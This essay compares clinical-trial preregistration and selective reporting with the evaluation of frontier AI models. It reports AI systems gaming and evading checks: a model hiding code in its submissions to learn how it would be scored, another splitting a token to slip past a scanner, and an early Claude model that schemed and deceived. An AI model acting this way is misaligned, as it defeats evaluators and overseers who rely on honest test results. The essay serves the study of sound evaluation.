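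The simplest remedy is to name one primary endpoint. Statisticians can also divide the error rate by the number of endpoints. With 20 endpoints, each has to pass at 0.0025, which lowers the overall chance of a false positive to just under 5%, but the trial may miss a modest benefit. They can also test the endpoints in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. All of these methods depend on knowing how many endpoints the sponsor tested and in what order, which readers can check only if the sponsor wrote the list beforehand.

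### The journals' rule and the US law

In 1997 Congress ordered a registry of trials, at first for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Medical journals then gave researchers a stronger reason to use it. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would not publish unregistered trials. Sponsors had to register trials starting on or after 1 July 2005 before the first patient enrolled. Between May and October 2005 the number of entries on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000. By June 2020 it had reached 341,988, according to *Registering Study Analysis Plans (SAPs) Before Dissecting Your Data*.

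The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 made registration a broader legal duty, covering most controlled drug trials after phase 1 that fall under the FDA's authority. Sponsors must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, a slightly looser deadline than the journals set, and must normally post results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary endpoint. The Act allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for violations that continue after a warning. A federal rule that took effect in 2017 also requires sponsors to upload the full protocol and statistical analysis plan when they post results.

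Many trials still begin unregistered. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* found that researchers had preregistered about 59% of the trials it covered. Journals that require registration can change researchers' behaviour because researchers badly want to publish in them. AI developers publish their safety results in their own system cards, so a rule that outcome measures be fixed before testing would need support from others, such as evaluators, a regulator or large customers.

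### Large heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The paper covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

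Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main result after the trial, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000. In that earlier period, 7 of the 30 publications did not specify a primary outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin checked other explanations. The later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to use a placebo (64% against 60%), so tougher comparisons don't explain the fall. Industry involvement was very common after 2000, but it would normally make results more favourable. However, ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become much more involved in designing the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change. Every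 later trial had registered and no earlier trial had, so the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

The dates of the trials are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry was not yet open, so they registered before publishing but not before starting. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better protocols and stricter reporting, which were spreading at the same time.

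Cancer trials do not show the same pattern. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that reports of registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as reports of unregistered ones, even after adjusting for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. One explanation it offers is that sponsors were quicker to register trials they expected to go well. Testing several endpoints without correction raises the chance of a false positive, but it is uncertain how much effect registration has had in practice.

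### Deciding in advance how to count disruptions

The 30 missing patients in the heart trial illustrate a problem that naming an endpoint doesn't solve. Patients stop taking the drug, take another one as well, or die before the final measurement. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, addressed this in E9(R1) by asking sponsors to define an estimand, the exact quantity a trial is meant to estimate. An estimand has five parts: the treatments being compared, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure (such as a difference in averages), and a rule for each kind of intercurrent event. An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment starts and changes what the outcome means or makes it impossible to measure.

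The guideline describes five kinds of rule. Suppose a trial measures blood sugar after 26 weeks on a new diabetes drug, and some patients do so badly that their doctors give them a second medicine.

| Strategy | How the trial counts patients who needed the second medicine |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use their blood sugar at week 26, whatever else they took |
| Composite | Count them as failures of the new drug |
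| Hypothetical | Estimate what their blood sugar would have been without the second medicine |
| While on treatment | Use their readings from before they took it |
| Principal stratum | Study only the kind of patient who would not have needed it |

The treatment policy strategy estimates what a health service can expect if doctors prescribe the drug in ordinary practice. The hypothetical strategy comes closer to measuring the drug's own effect, but it depends on assumptions about what would have happened under circumstances that did not occur. The sponsor has to decide which question the trial should answer before it sees the data. It also has to plan sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation under different assumptions to see how much the result changes.

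### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating similarly disrupted METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

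| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Closest E9(R1) strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Composite |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | None |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Treatment policy |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable. The remaining attempts are not a fair sample of what the model would have done without cheating, because it may cheat more on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Drug trials have the same problem when analysts leave out patients who quit. Trial researchers can't return a patient to the first day of the trial, but AI evaluators can fix the bug and run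 the same model on the same task again.

METR's standard method already counted cheating as failure, which gives a result of 11.3 hours. When such a rule is on record, neither an evaluator nor a developer can try all three methods and quietly publish the most convenient number. METR published all three results and called none of them robust, which was more useful than publishing the standard figure alone.

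Applying the rule could not establish whether METR had caught every case of cheating, or whether a given shortcut broke the task's instructions or was merely clever. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The rule also did not make 11.3 hours the right number for judging risk, because a model that extracts hidden source code has failed the task as METR set it but has shown a skill that could be dangerous elsewhere. Estimates beyond 270 hours are far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

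METR, which worked under a non-disclosure agreement, still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this largely on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A preregistration that covered only the time horizon would have left out much of the evidence. A fuller preregistration would have named the other evidence and specified what METR would do if the sources disagreed.

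### What an AI preregistration could contain

Drug sponsors usually hope a trial will find an effect, whereas AI developers usually hope a test for dangerous abilities will find nothing, so selective reporting by developers would tend to hide danger. If a model has a dangerous ability and each of five independent tests has a 20% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one test misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that published only that test would make the model look safe.

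A preregistration for such a test could have entries like these. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The identifier of the version under test, and a promise to repeat key tests if the released version differs |
| Tools and effort | A command line and web search; at least 40 staff hours spent improving prompts; a version without safety refusals |
| Attempts | 20 per task, reporting both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once |
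| Threshold | Further safeguards before release if the upper end of the 95% interval exceeds 20 hours |
| Cheating | Failure in the main analysis, success in a second one, and a rerun once the evaluator has fixed the bug |

The checkpoint needs an identifier because the developer could otherwise test one version and release another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest giving each version an arbitrary code, which lets outsiders tell versions apart without learning how the developer built them. They also explain that evaluators may need a version without safety refusals, because an evaluator learns little about whether a model can answer a dangerous question if it refuses to.

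The entry on effort should set a minimum. An evaluator who has spent the planned 40 hours and sees the model improving should be free to continue, provided the report separates the planned work from the extra work. With a fixed maximum, the developer would benefit from a weak attempt to draw out the model's abilities.

The number of attempts a model gets can change an evaluation's result as much as the number of endpoints can change a drug trial's. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The average success rate may be the better measure if every failure has serious consequences, while the chance of at least one success matters more if an attacker can keep trying at no risk.

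The plan also has to specify which figure the evaluator will compare with the threshold. Under the example plan's 20-hour limit, METR's main estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed, but the upper end of its interval, 40 hours, would not. The choice of figure also matters for rare behaviour. If an evaluator sees no sabotage in a set of independent runs, the upper limit of a 95% interval for the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. The true rate could therefore still be about 10% after 30 runs, 1% after 300, or 0.1% after 3,000.

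### Preregistered AI studies of 2026

Researchers have begun to preregister studies of language models. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out that ordinary preregistration has a weakness in these studies because anyone can query a public model at any time. A researcher can try prompts privately until one gives the desired answer, "preregister" that prompt, and run it again. They call this p-hacking, the usual term for adjusting an analysis until its result is statistically significant.

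Their remedy is to register the complete procedure and a rule for choosing a model that does not exist yet, then run the study on the first eligible model to come out. They tested this with two questions whose true answers they knew. One asked models to identify AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so any sizeable share of "AI" verdicts was false. The other asked which of two days of eating had fewer calories, when the later day had fewer about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, a setup that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for the first question and 72.7% for the second.

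Thomas and colleagues then applied the procedure to their own study. They registered it on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model was Grok 4.20. Seven setups had produced false results on the previous model, but six of them failed to do so on Grok. For the calorie question, the study counted a setup as successful hacking at 53%, using only 100 pairs of days. Chance can easily produce 53 out of 100, so some of the effects that disappeared may have been noise. The team also reports results for other thresholds.

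Outside evaluators can't try their prompts on an unreleased model until the developer gives them access, so a plan they register the day before offers much the same protection as registering a drug trial's outcome measures before the trial starts. The developer's own tests are harder to protect because its staff may have used the model for weeks.

Other studies fixed their methods in different ways:

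- For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers locked their predictions, prompts, pass criteria and scoring scripts before collecting the main data. Their software stopped if a company returned a different model version from the one in the plan.
- For *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers set numerical bands for 13 results and scored the final test data once. Nine results came out as predicted, and the paper lists the outcome of every claim.
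- In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), any recorded departure from the plan reduced every claim to "descriptive only". The researchers recorded one and applied the rule to themselves.

*IatroBench* (2026), which tests what models leave out when answering medical questions, may be the most instructive case. Its researchers registered eight hypotheses before collecting the main data and later published a table of their changes. They had planned to exclude empty answers, but instead gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4 for harmful omission. Under the original rule, five of the six models met the criterion for the first hypothesis, and GPT-5.2 did not. An empty answer is an intercurrent event much like a cheating attempt, and readers can judge the change because they can see both rules.

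None of these studies tested an unreleased model to inform its release. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, could encourage preregistration. Its checklist has an item on whether an evaluation's makers publicly registered the design before building it, including how they would select tasks and what access to the model they would have.

### Naming the safety claims first

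Apollo Research has taken a step in this direction without calling it preregistration. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer should set out to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) named four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

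1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

When Apollo Research announced its four-month pilot at OpenAI in November, it listed four matching areas of investigation. Readers can therefore use this public list to check whether the eventual report omits any of the four.

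The claims work like endpoints, but most of them are much less exact. One confirmed attempt would disprove the third claim. The second depends on what counts as a "strong" evaluation and on how rare a behaviour must be for evaluators to say that a model has no tendency towards it. To make the second claim something like a primary endpoint, Apollo would have to specify the tests, the number of runs and a threshold. It may be too early to set some of those numbers, because this kind of work is new, but Apollo could at least record them before each round of tests.

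### Leaving room for discovery

A fixed plan can only test for outcomes that its writers thought of. In the early 1990s, Pfizer was developing sildenafil as a heart drug when men in an early trial reported erections, which no endpoint covered. AI evaluators face even more surprises, because a general-purpose model can do so many things. For example, OpenAI's paused model split an authentication token to get past a scanner, and nobody would have planned in advance to count how often it did that.

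*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists the freedom to follow up unexpected findings among the main benefits of putting evaluators inside a company. In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A strict list of endpoints could have made that search worse.

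Drug developers separate exploration from confirmation. Pfizer ran new trials of the drug that became Viagra, with erectile function as the endpoint. AI evaluators can likewise search freely, label their findings as exploratory, and then write a fixed plan to measure how often a behaviour occurs. Orallo, a researcher interviewed in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, objected to announcing a discovery in a paper after trying one prompt. Orallo said the useful questions for safety are how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and what mechanism produces it.

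Some discoveries, however, need no second test. One sandbox escape is enough to establish that a model can escape, and the developer should act on it immediately. Preregistration matters more for claims about how often a behavior occurs, and most for claims that it does not occur.

### Keeping the questions secret

Publishing a test in advance can also spoil it. If the questions end up in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, and a model that has seen a safety test may learn what tests look like. Bucknall and colleagues point out that even publishing the scoring method can tempt developers to build a model that merely satisfies it. Trial registries never had to deal with this because a drug can't learn from a published protocol.

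Sealed registration would solve part of the problem. An evaluator writes the full plan, adds a long random number, and runs the file through a hash function, a standard program that turns any file into a short string of characters. The evaluator publishes only the string, with a date. Nobody can work out the plan from the string, but changing even a comma in the plan would produce a different one. After the test, the evaluator shows the file to the public or to a trusted reader, who runs the same program and checks that the strings match.

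The evaluator could still cheat by sealing 20 plans and opening only the one that worked, which is the multiple-endpoint problem again. A registry for sealed plans would therefore have to show how many plans each evaluator had filed for a test and require the evaluator to open all of them, at least to a trusted reader.

Sealing also stops protecting the questions once the test begins, because most evaluators send them to a model on the developer's computers, where the developer may be able to record them. Bucknall and colleagues describe the broader difficulty as a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The evaluator needs to know which model it is testing and perhaps how it works, while the developer may want to see the evaluator's data and methods. In their example, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" questions of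 the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, because the benchmark's makers did not want to expose the fully hidden set to a company's servers.

The same paper explores cryptographic methods and special hardware that could let an evaluator run a test without either side revealing its secrets. In the meantime, an evaluator can ask the developer not to record or train on its questions, though it usually has no way to check. It can also write new questions for each model, which costs more and makes scores harder to compare. Much of the plan needs no secrecy. Before the test, an evaluator can publish the checkpoint's identifier, the number of attempts, the threshold and how it will treat cheating, and seal only the questions, answers and detailed scoring instructions.

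## Results left out or changed after the test

Writing the plan first only helps if someone later compares it with the published results. Researchers have done this for hundreds of drug trials and found three common faults:

- **Publication bias:** the sponsor or investigators leave a whole trial unpublished because of its result.
- **Outcome switching:** they publish the trial but drop, add or promote endpoints after seeing the data.
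- **Spin:** they describe the results more favourably than the data allow.

Readers can often spot spin by checking a paper's conclusion against its tables. The other two faults may not be visible in the paper, so finding them usually requires a separate record made before the results came in.

### Danish protocols

Ethics committees hold one such record, because they see the protocol before a trial starts. *Empirical evidence for selective reporting of outcomes in randomized trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials with 122 journal articles about them. The committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the investigators had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

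In an average trial, the articles also reported half of the efficacy outcomes and 65% of the harm outcomes in too little detail for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several trials. Outcomes with statistically significant results had higher odds of being fully reported than those without, by a factor of 2.4 for efficacy outcomes and 4.7 for harm outcomes. Of the 49 investigators who answered a question about unreported outcomes, 42 denied having any, despite clear evidence that they did.

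*Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* found a similar pattern in a broader set of articles, where incompletely reported outcomes had about twice the odds of being non-significant. When the researchers asked the articles' authors why they had omitted efficacy outcomes, common answers were lack of space, lack of clinical importance and lack of statistical significance, the last of which is an admission of selective reporting.

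### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

A sponsor that wants approval must give the FDA the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials, including those it never publishes. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and several colleagues compared the agency's files on 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published about them. The files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

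The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and the sponsors published 37 of those. Of the other 36, the sponsors left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that made the drug appear to work, and published only three in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

The problem was much worse for some drugs than for others. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reuses Turner's data, reports that results were unpublished for none of the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials, 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials. A doctor using journals to choose between these drugs would therefore have seen results from every fluoxetine trial but from fewer than half of the trials for each of the other two.

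*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The effect sizes below are the differences in improvement between drug and placebo, in standard deviations.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a positive result that sponsors published accurately | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
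| Effect size in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The follow-up counts one more of the older trials as lacking a positive result than the 2008 paper did.)

Reporting had improved, but serious faults remained. The sponsor of vilazodone ran seven trials and published the two positive ones but not the five negative ones. The sponsor of desvenlafaxine merged two negative trials into one article and changed how it handled data from patients who had dropped out. The article reported a significant benefit in the abstract and at the start of the results section, while the non-significant results of the separate trials did not appear until the fifth page of that section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the results reported by the FDA, they found no significant benefit.

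The follow-up covers few trials and a single class of drug. Its estimate of the remaining exaggeration also depends on which doses are counted. The gap between the journals and the files shrank to about zero when the analysis included only doses the FDA had clearly approved. Turner's team thinks the registration rules probably contributed to the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

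### Study 329

Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, shows how investigators can write a positive paper about a negative trial. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began the study in 1994. It enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression, who took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks.

The protocol named two primary outcomes. One was the average change in score on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression. The other was the share of patients whose score fell by at least half or reached 8 or lower. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than the placebo on either, or on any of the protocol's six secondary outcomes.

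The investigators also tested at least 19 other measures, and paroxetine did significantly better on four of them. If all 27 measures had been independent and the drug had done nothing, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 75%. Four favourable results would still have been unusual, but measures of depression overlap heavily, so a false positive on one makes false positives on others more likely.

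A 1998 internal company document called it "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trial had not demonstrated efficacy. The paper, published in 2001, highlighted the favourable measures and concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents. It also described suicidal thoughts and behaviour as "emotional lability", a term few doctors would find alarming.

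In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis in the *BMJ* that followed the original protocol. Average Hamilton scores had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and the differences were not statistically significant. The team counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour, compared with the five reported in the 2001 paper. The original investigators rejected the charge of misreporting and said their work had met the best research standards of its time.

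The team could do the reanalysis because GSK had put its full internal report online after New York's attorney general sued it in 2004, and later gave the team access to data on individual patients. Even then, the team had time to check the original patient forms for only about a third of the participants. Readers of the 2001 paper had none of these records, and it took another fourteen years for a journal to publish a full account that followed the protocol.

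### How journals answered corrections

By 2015 the registries let outsiders find switched outcomes within days of publication. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether journals would correct them. For six weeks the team checked every trial in five leading medical journals against its protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, its registry entry. If the outcomes did not match, the team wrote to the journal.

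All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT lets investigators change outcomes after a trial has started if they declare and explain the change in the paper, and the team counted such changes as correct. The team still found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
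|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |

The *BMJ* published its letters only as online comments, but it formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter.

Editors at the *New England Journal* wrote that they had no room for every outcome and that interested readers could compare the reported outcomes with the planned ones themselves. Each comparison took the team between one and seven hours. Yet the articles reported an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. *JAMA*'s editors considered registry errors mainly the responsibility of whoever runs the registry. The *Annals* editors objected that planning in advance "is not an altar at which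 to worship", since a trial's first plan may be poor. CONSORT allows declared changes for that reason, but investigators had declared only 14% of the new outcomes.

The team published its working for each trial so that journals and investigators could check it. They found two errors among the 756 discrepancies the team had reported. The *New England Journal* made at least one mistake when it disputed the findings on a hepatitis C trial. Its editors pointed to results from the fourth week of treatment, but the planned outcome was a measurement four weeks after treatment ended.

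The team counted every missing secondary outcome and did not judge whether a change affected the conclusion, so the 58 trials did not necessarily mislead doctors. By a narrower measure, 13 of the 67 trials left out at least one planned primary outcome altogether.

### A reporting law without fines

In a 2020 study in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked whether sponsors posted their results on ClinicalTrials.gov on time, as the FDA Amendments Act requires. Of 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019, sponsors had reported results for 41% on time and for 64% overall. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors outside the US government. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

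The US health department's inspector general later examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health whose results were due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had posted results late for 12 trials and had not posted them at all for 25, so just over half broke the rule. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than $5 billion in possible fines under the Act remained uncollected, apparently for lack of political will.

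The law did make the failures easy to count, because anyone can see when a registered trial has passed its deadline without reporting results. There is no similar public list of the tests AI developers have run, so the documented AI cases were discovered in other ways.

### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. The operators turn the votes into scores, much as chess organisations rate players. They also let developers privately test unreleased models on the site.

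*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that this favours developers that test many versions and publish the score of only one. It reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

Testing many versions raises a developer's best score even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. Suppose the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 10 points (a 95% margin of about ±20 points). If a developer submits identical copies and keeps the best score, the expected gain is as follows.

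| Copies tested | Expected gain from keeping the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

In March 2025 the researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the operators that they were the same, so any difference between the scores had to come from chance. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, and nine other models ranked between them. A developer that tests both versions can publish only the higher score, and nobody else will know about the lower one.

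The operators said the paper contained factual errors and questionable analysis. They argued that developers who submit fewer models are not treated unfairly, because every developer is welcome to submit more, and that publishing scores for models nobody can use makes no sense. They have a point when the versions really differ. A drug sponsor may also try several doses in phase 2 and keep the best. But it then tests that dose on new patients in phase 3, and a lucky phase 2 result does not count towards the phase 3 result. A leaderboard can get the same protection by scoring a released model only on votes cast after its release.

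The study had data on the number of private versions but not on their final scores. It therefore shows that developers could choose a flattering result and how much they might gain by doing so, but not how much any particular developer did gain.

A score can also mislead when the tested version differs from the released one. Meta advertised a high Arena score for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, then released a different version, which later ranked far lower. Arena's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected, and they changed the policy.

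A similar gap appeared between two scores for OpenAI's o3. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, measured about 10% when the model came out in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different set of problems. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score close to Epoch's, but OpenAI emphasized the higher one in its announcement.

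### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report allows a rare comparison between what a developer told the public and what it wrote for a smaller audience. The company gave METR a private version of the report and other unpublished data. One of the questions was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

The answer mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two parts. AI capabilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than more computing power or other resources, caused the increase.

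Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

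The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But when an estimate is that close to a threshold, readers learn very little from knowing which side it falls on. If the estimate were 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure exceeded two would be about 46%. A reader told only "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably guess a much lower chance.

Two other details make the omission look less serious. The private version also said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public missed reasons to think it too high as well as too low. The public report also did not present the matter as settled, and SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, quoted Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment" than before. The omission seems closer to mild spin than to concealment, though it concerned the figure on which the threshold depended.

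In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He also acknowledged that redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. Most of the redacted evidence concerned a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

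By early November, Anthropic's public statements had moved closer to METR's. According to Cotra, the company wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

Anthropic had revised the threshold itself shortly before the assessment. The new policy took effect in July, and the report assessed that month's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the revision in its introduction, so it would count as a declared change under CONSORT. Anthropic has also published several speed-up figures in different documents. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from one for a Haiku model. These figures may not measure the same thing. If Anthropic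 named one primary measure and its calculation in advance, readers could tell whether a new figure reflected faster research or a different method.

### An unanswered survey question

METR had found a plainer error in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One of them left a question blank, and Anthropic's summary counted the blank as a "no".

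In a survey that small, one answer is about 6% of the total. METR's other objections included the survey's wording and the lack of attention to research that AI speeds up without fully automating. It judged the report's evidence inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low based on other evidence, some of it from METR's own tests.

METR could correct the summary because it had seen material that other readers had not. It then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what changed. This is better than what most journals in the COMPare study did.

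A developer can still block such a review if the contract allows it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report, also using the internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's publication review. But a veto can create publication bias, because readers might not learn that a vetoed review existed.

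### What system cards leave out

Some omissions are obvious because a whole document is missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. Each company may have tested its model thoroughly, but on release day outsiders could not tell whether the missing tests had been run.

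Researchers have also checked developers' disclosures against fixed lists. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though some of that fall may reflect the researchers' revisions to the list between the two editions. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

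The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It found no published internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. A missing result may be harmless, or the company may never have run the test. These indexes can't distinguish either case from a company hiding a bad result, which Turner could measure using the FDA's files.

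Developers do sometimes publish results that make them look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because of how often it schemed and deceived. Nobody knows how typical this is. The FDA had a record of all 74 trials in the 2008 antidepressant study, so researchers could determine that sponsors had left 23 of them unpublished. For AI, researchers have a count of private leaderboard versions without their scores, a few comparisons of private and public documents from one company, and lists of information that companies did not provide. This evidence shows that selective reporting can happen, but researchers can't use it to calculate a rate for any developer or for the industry.

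An outside evaluator with access to a developer's internal records could start to fill this gap. On the day of a release, the evaluator would list every safety test the developer had run on the model and mark each result as favourable or unfavourable. It would then count the results of each kind, both overall and in the system card. The developer could publish only these four totals and keep the tests themselves secret.

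## Independent boards that watch a trial while it runs

A data monitoring board looks at a trial's results while the trial is still running and can recommend stopping it, whereas comparing a protocol with the published paper can only reveal problems after patients have taken the drug. The board is usually the only oversight group that sees how patients on the drug compare with the control group. AI developers have safety committees, and since March 2026 a few outside evaluators have worked inside developers' offices, but nobody yet does quite what a monitoring board does while a model is in training.

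### How a board works

An advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed these boards in 1967. It reasoned that someone had to check the results during a trial to keep patients safe, and that the people running the trial could not be fully objective about those results. At first the boards mainly oversaw large government trials. Drug companies began to use them more in the 1990s.

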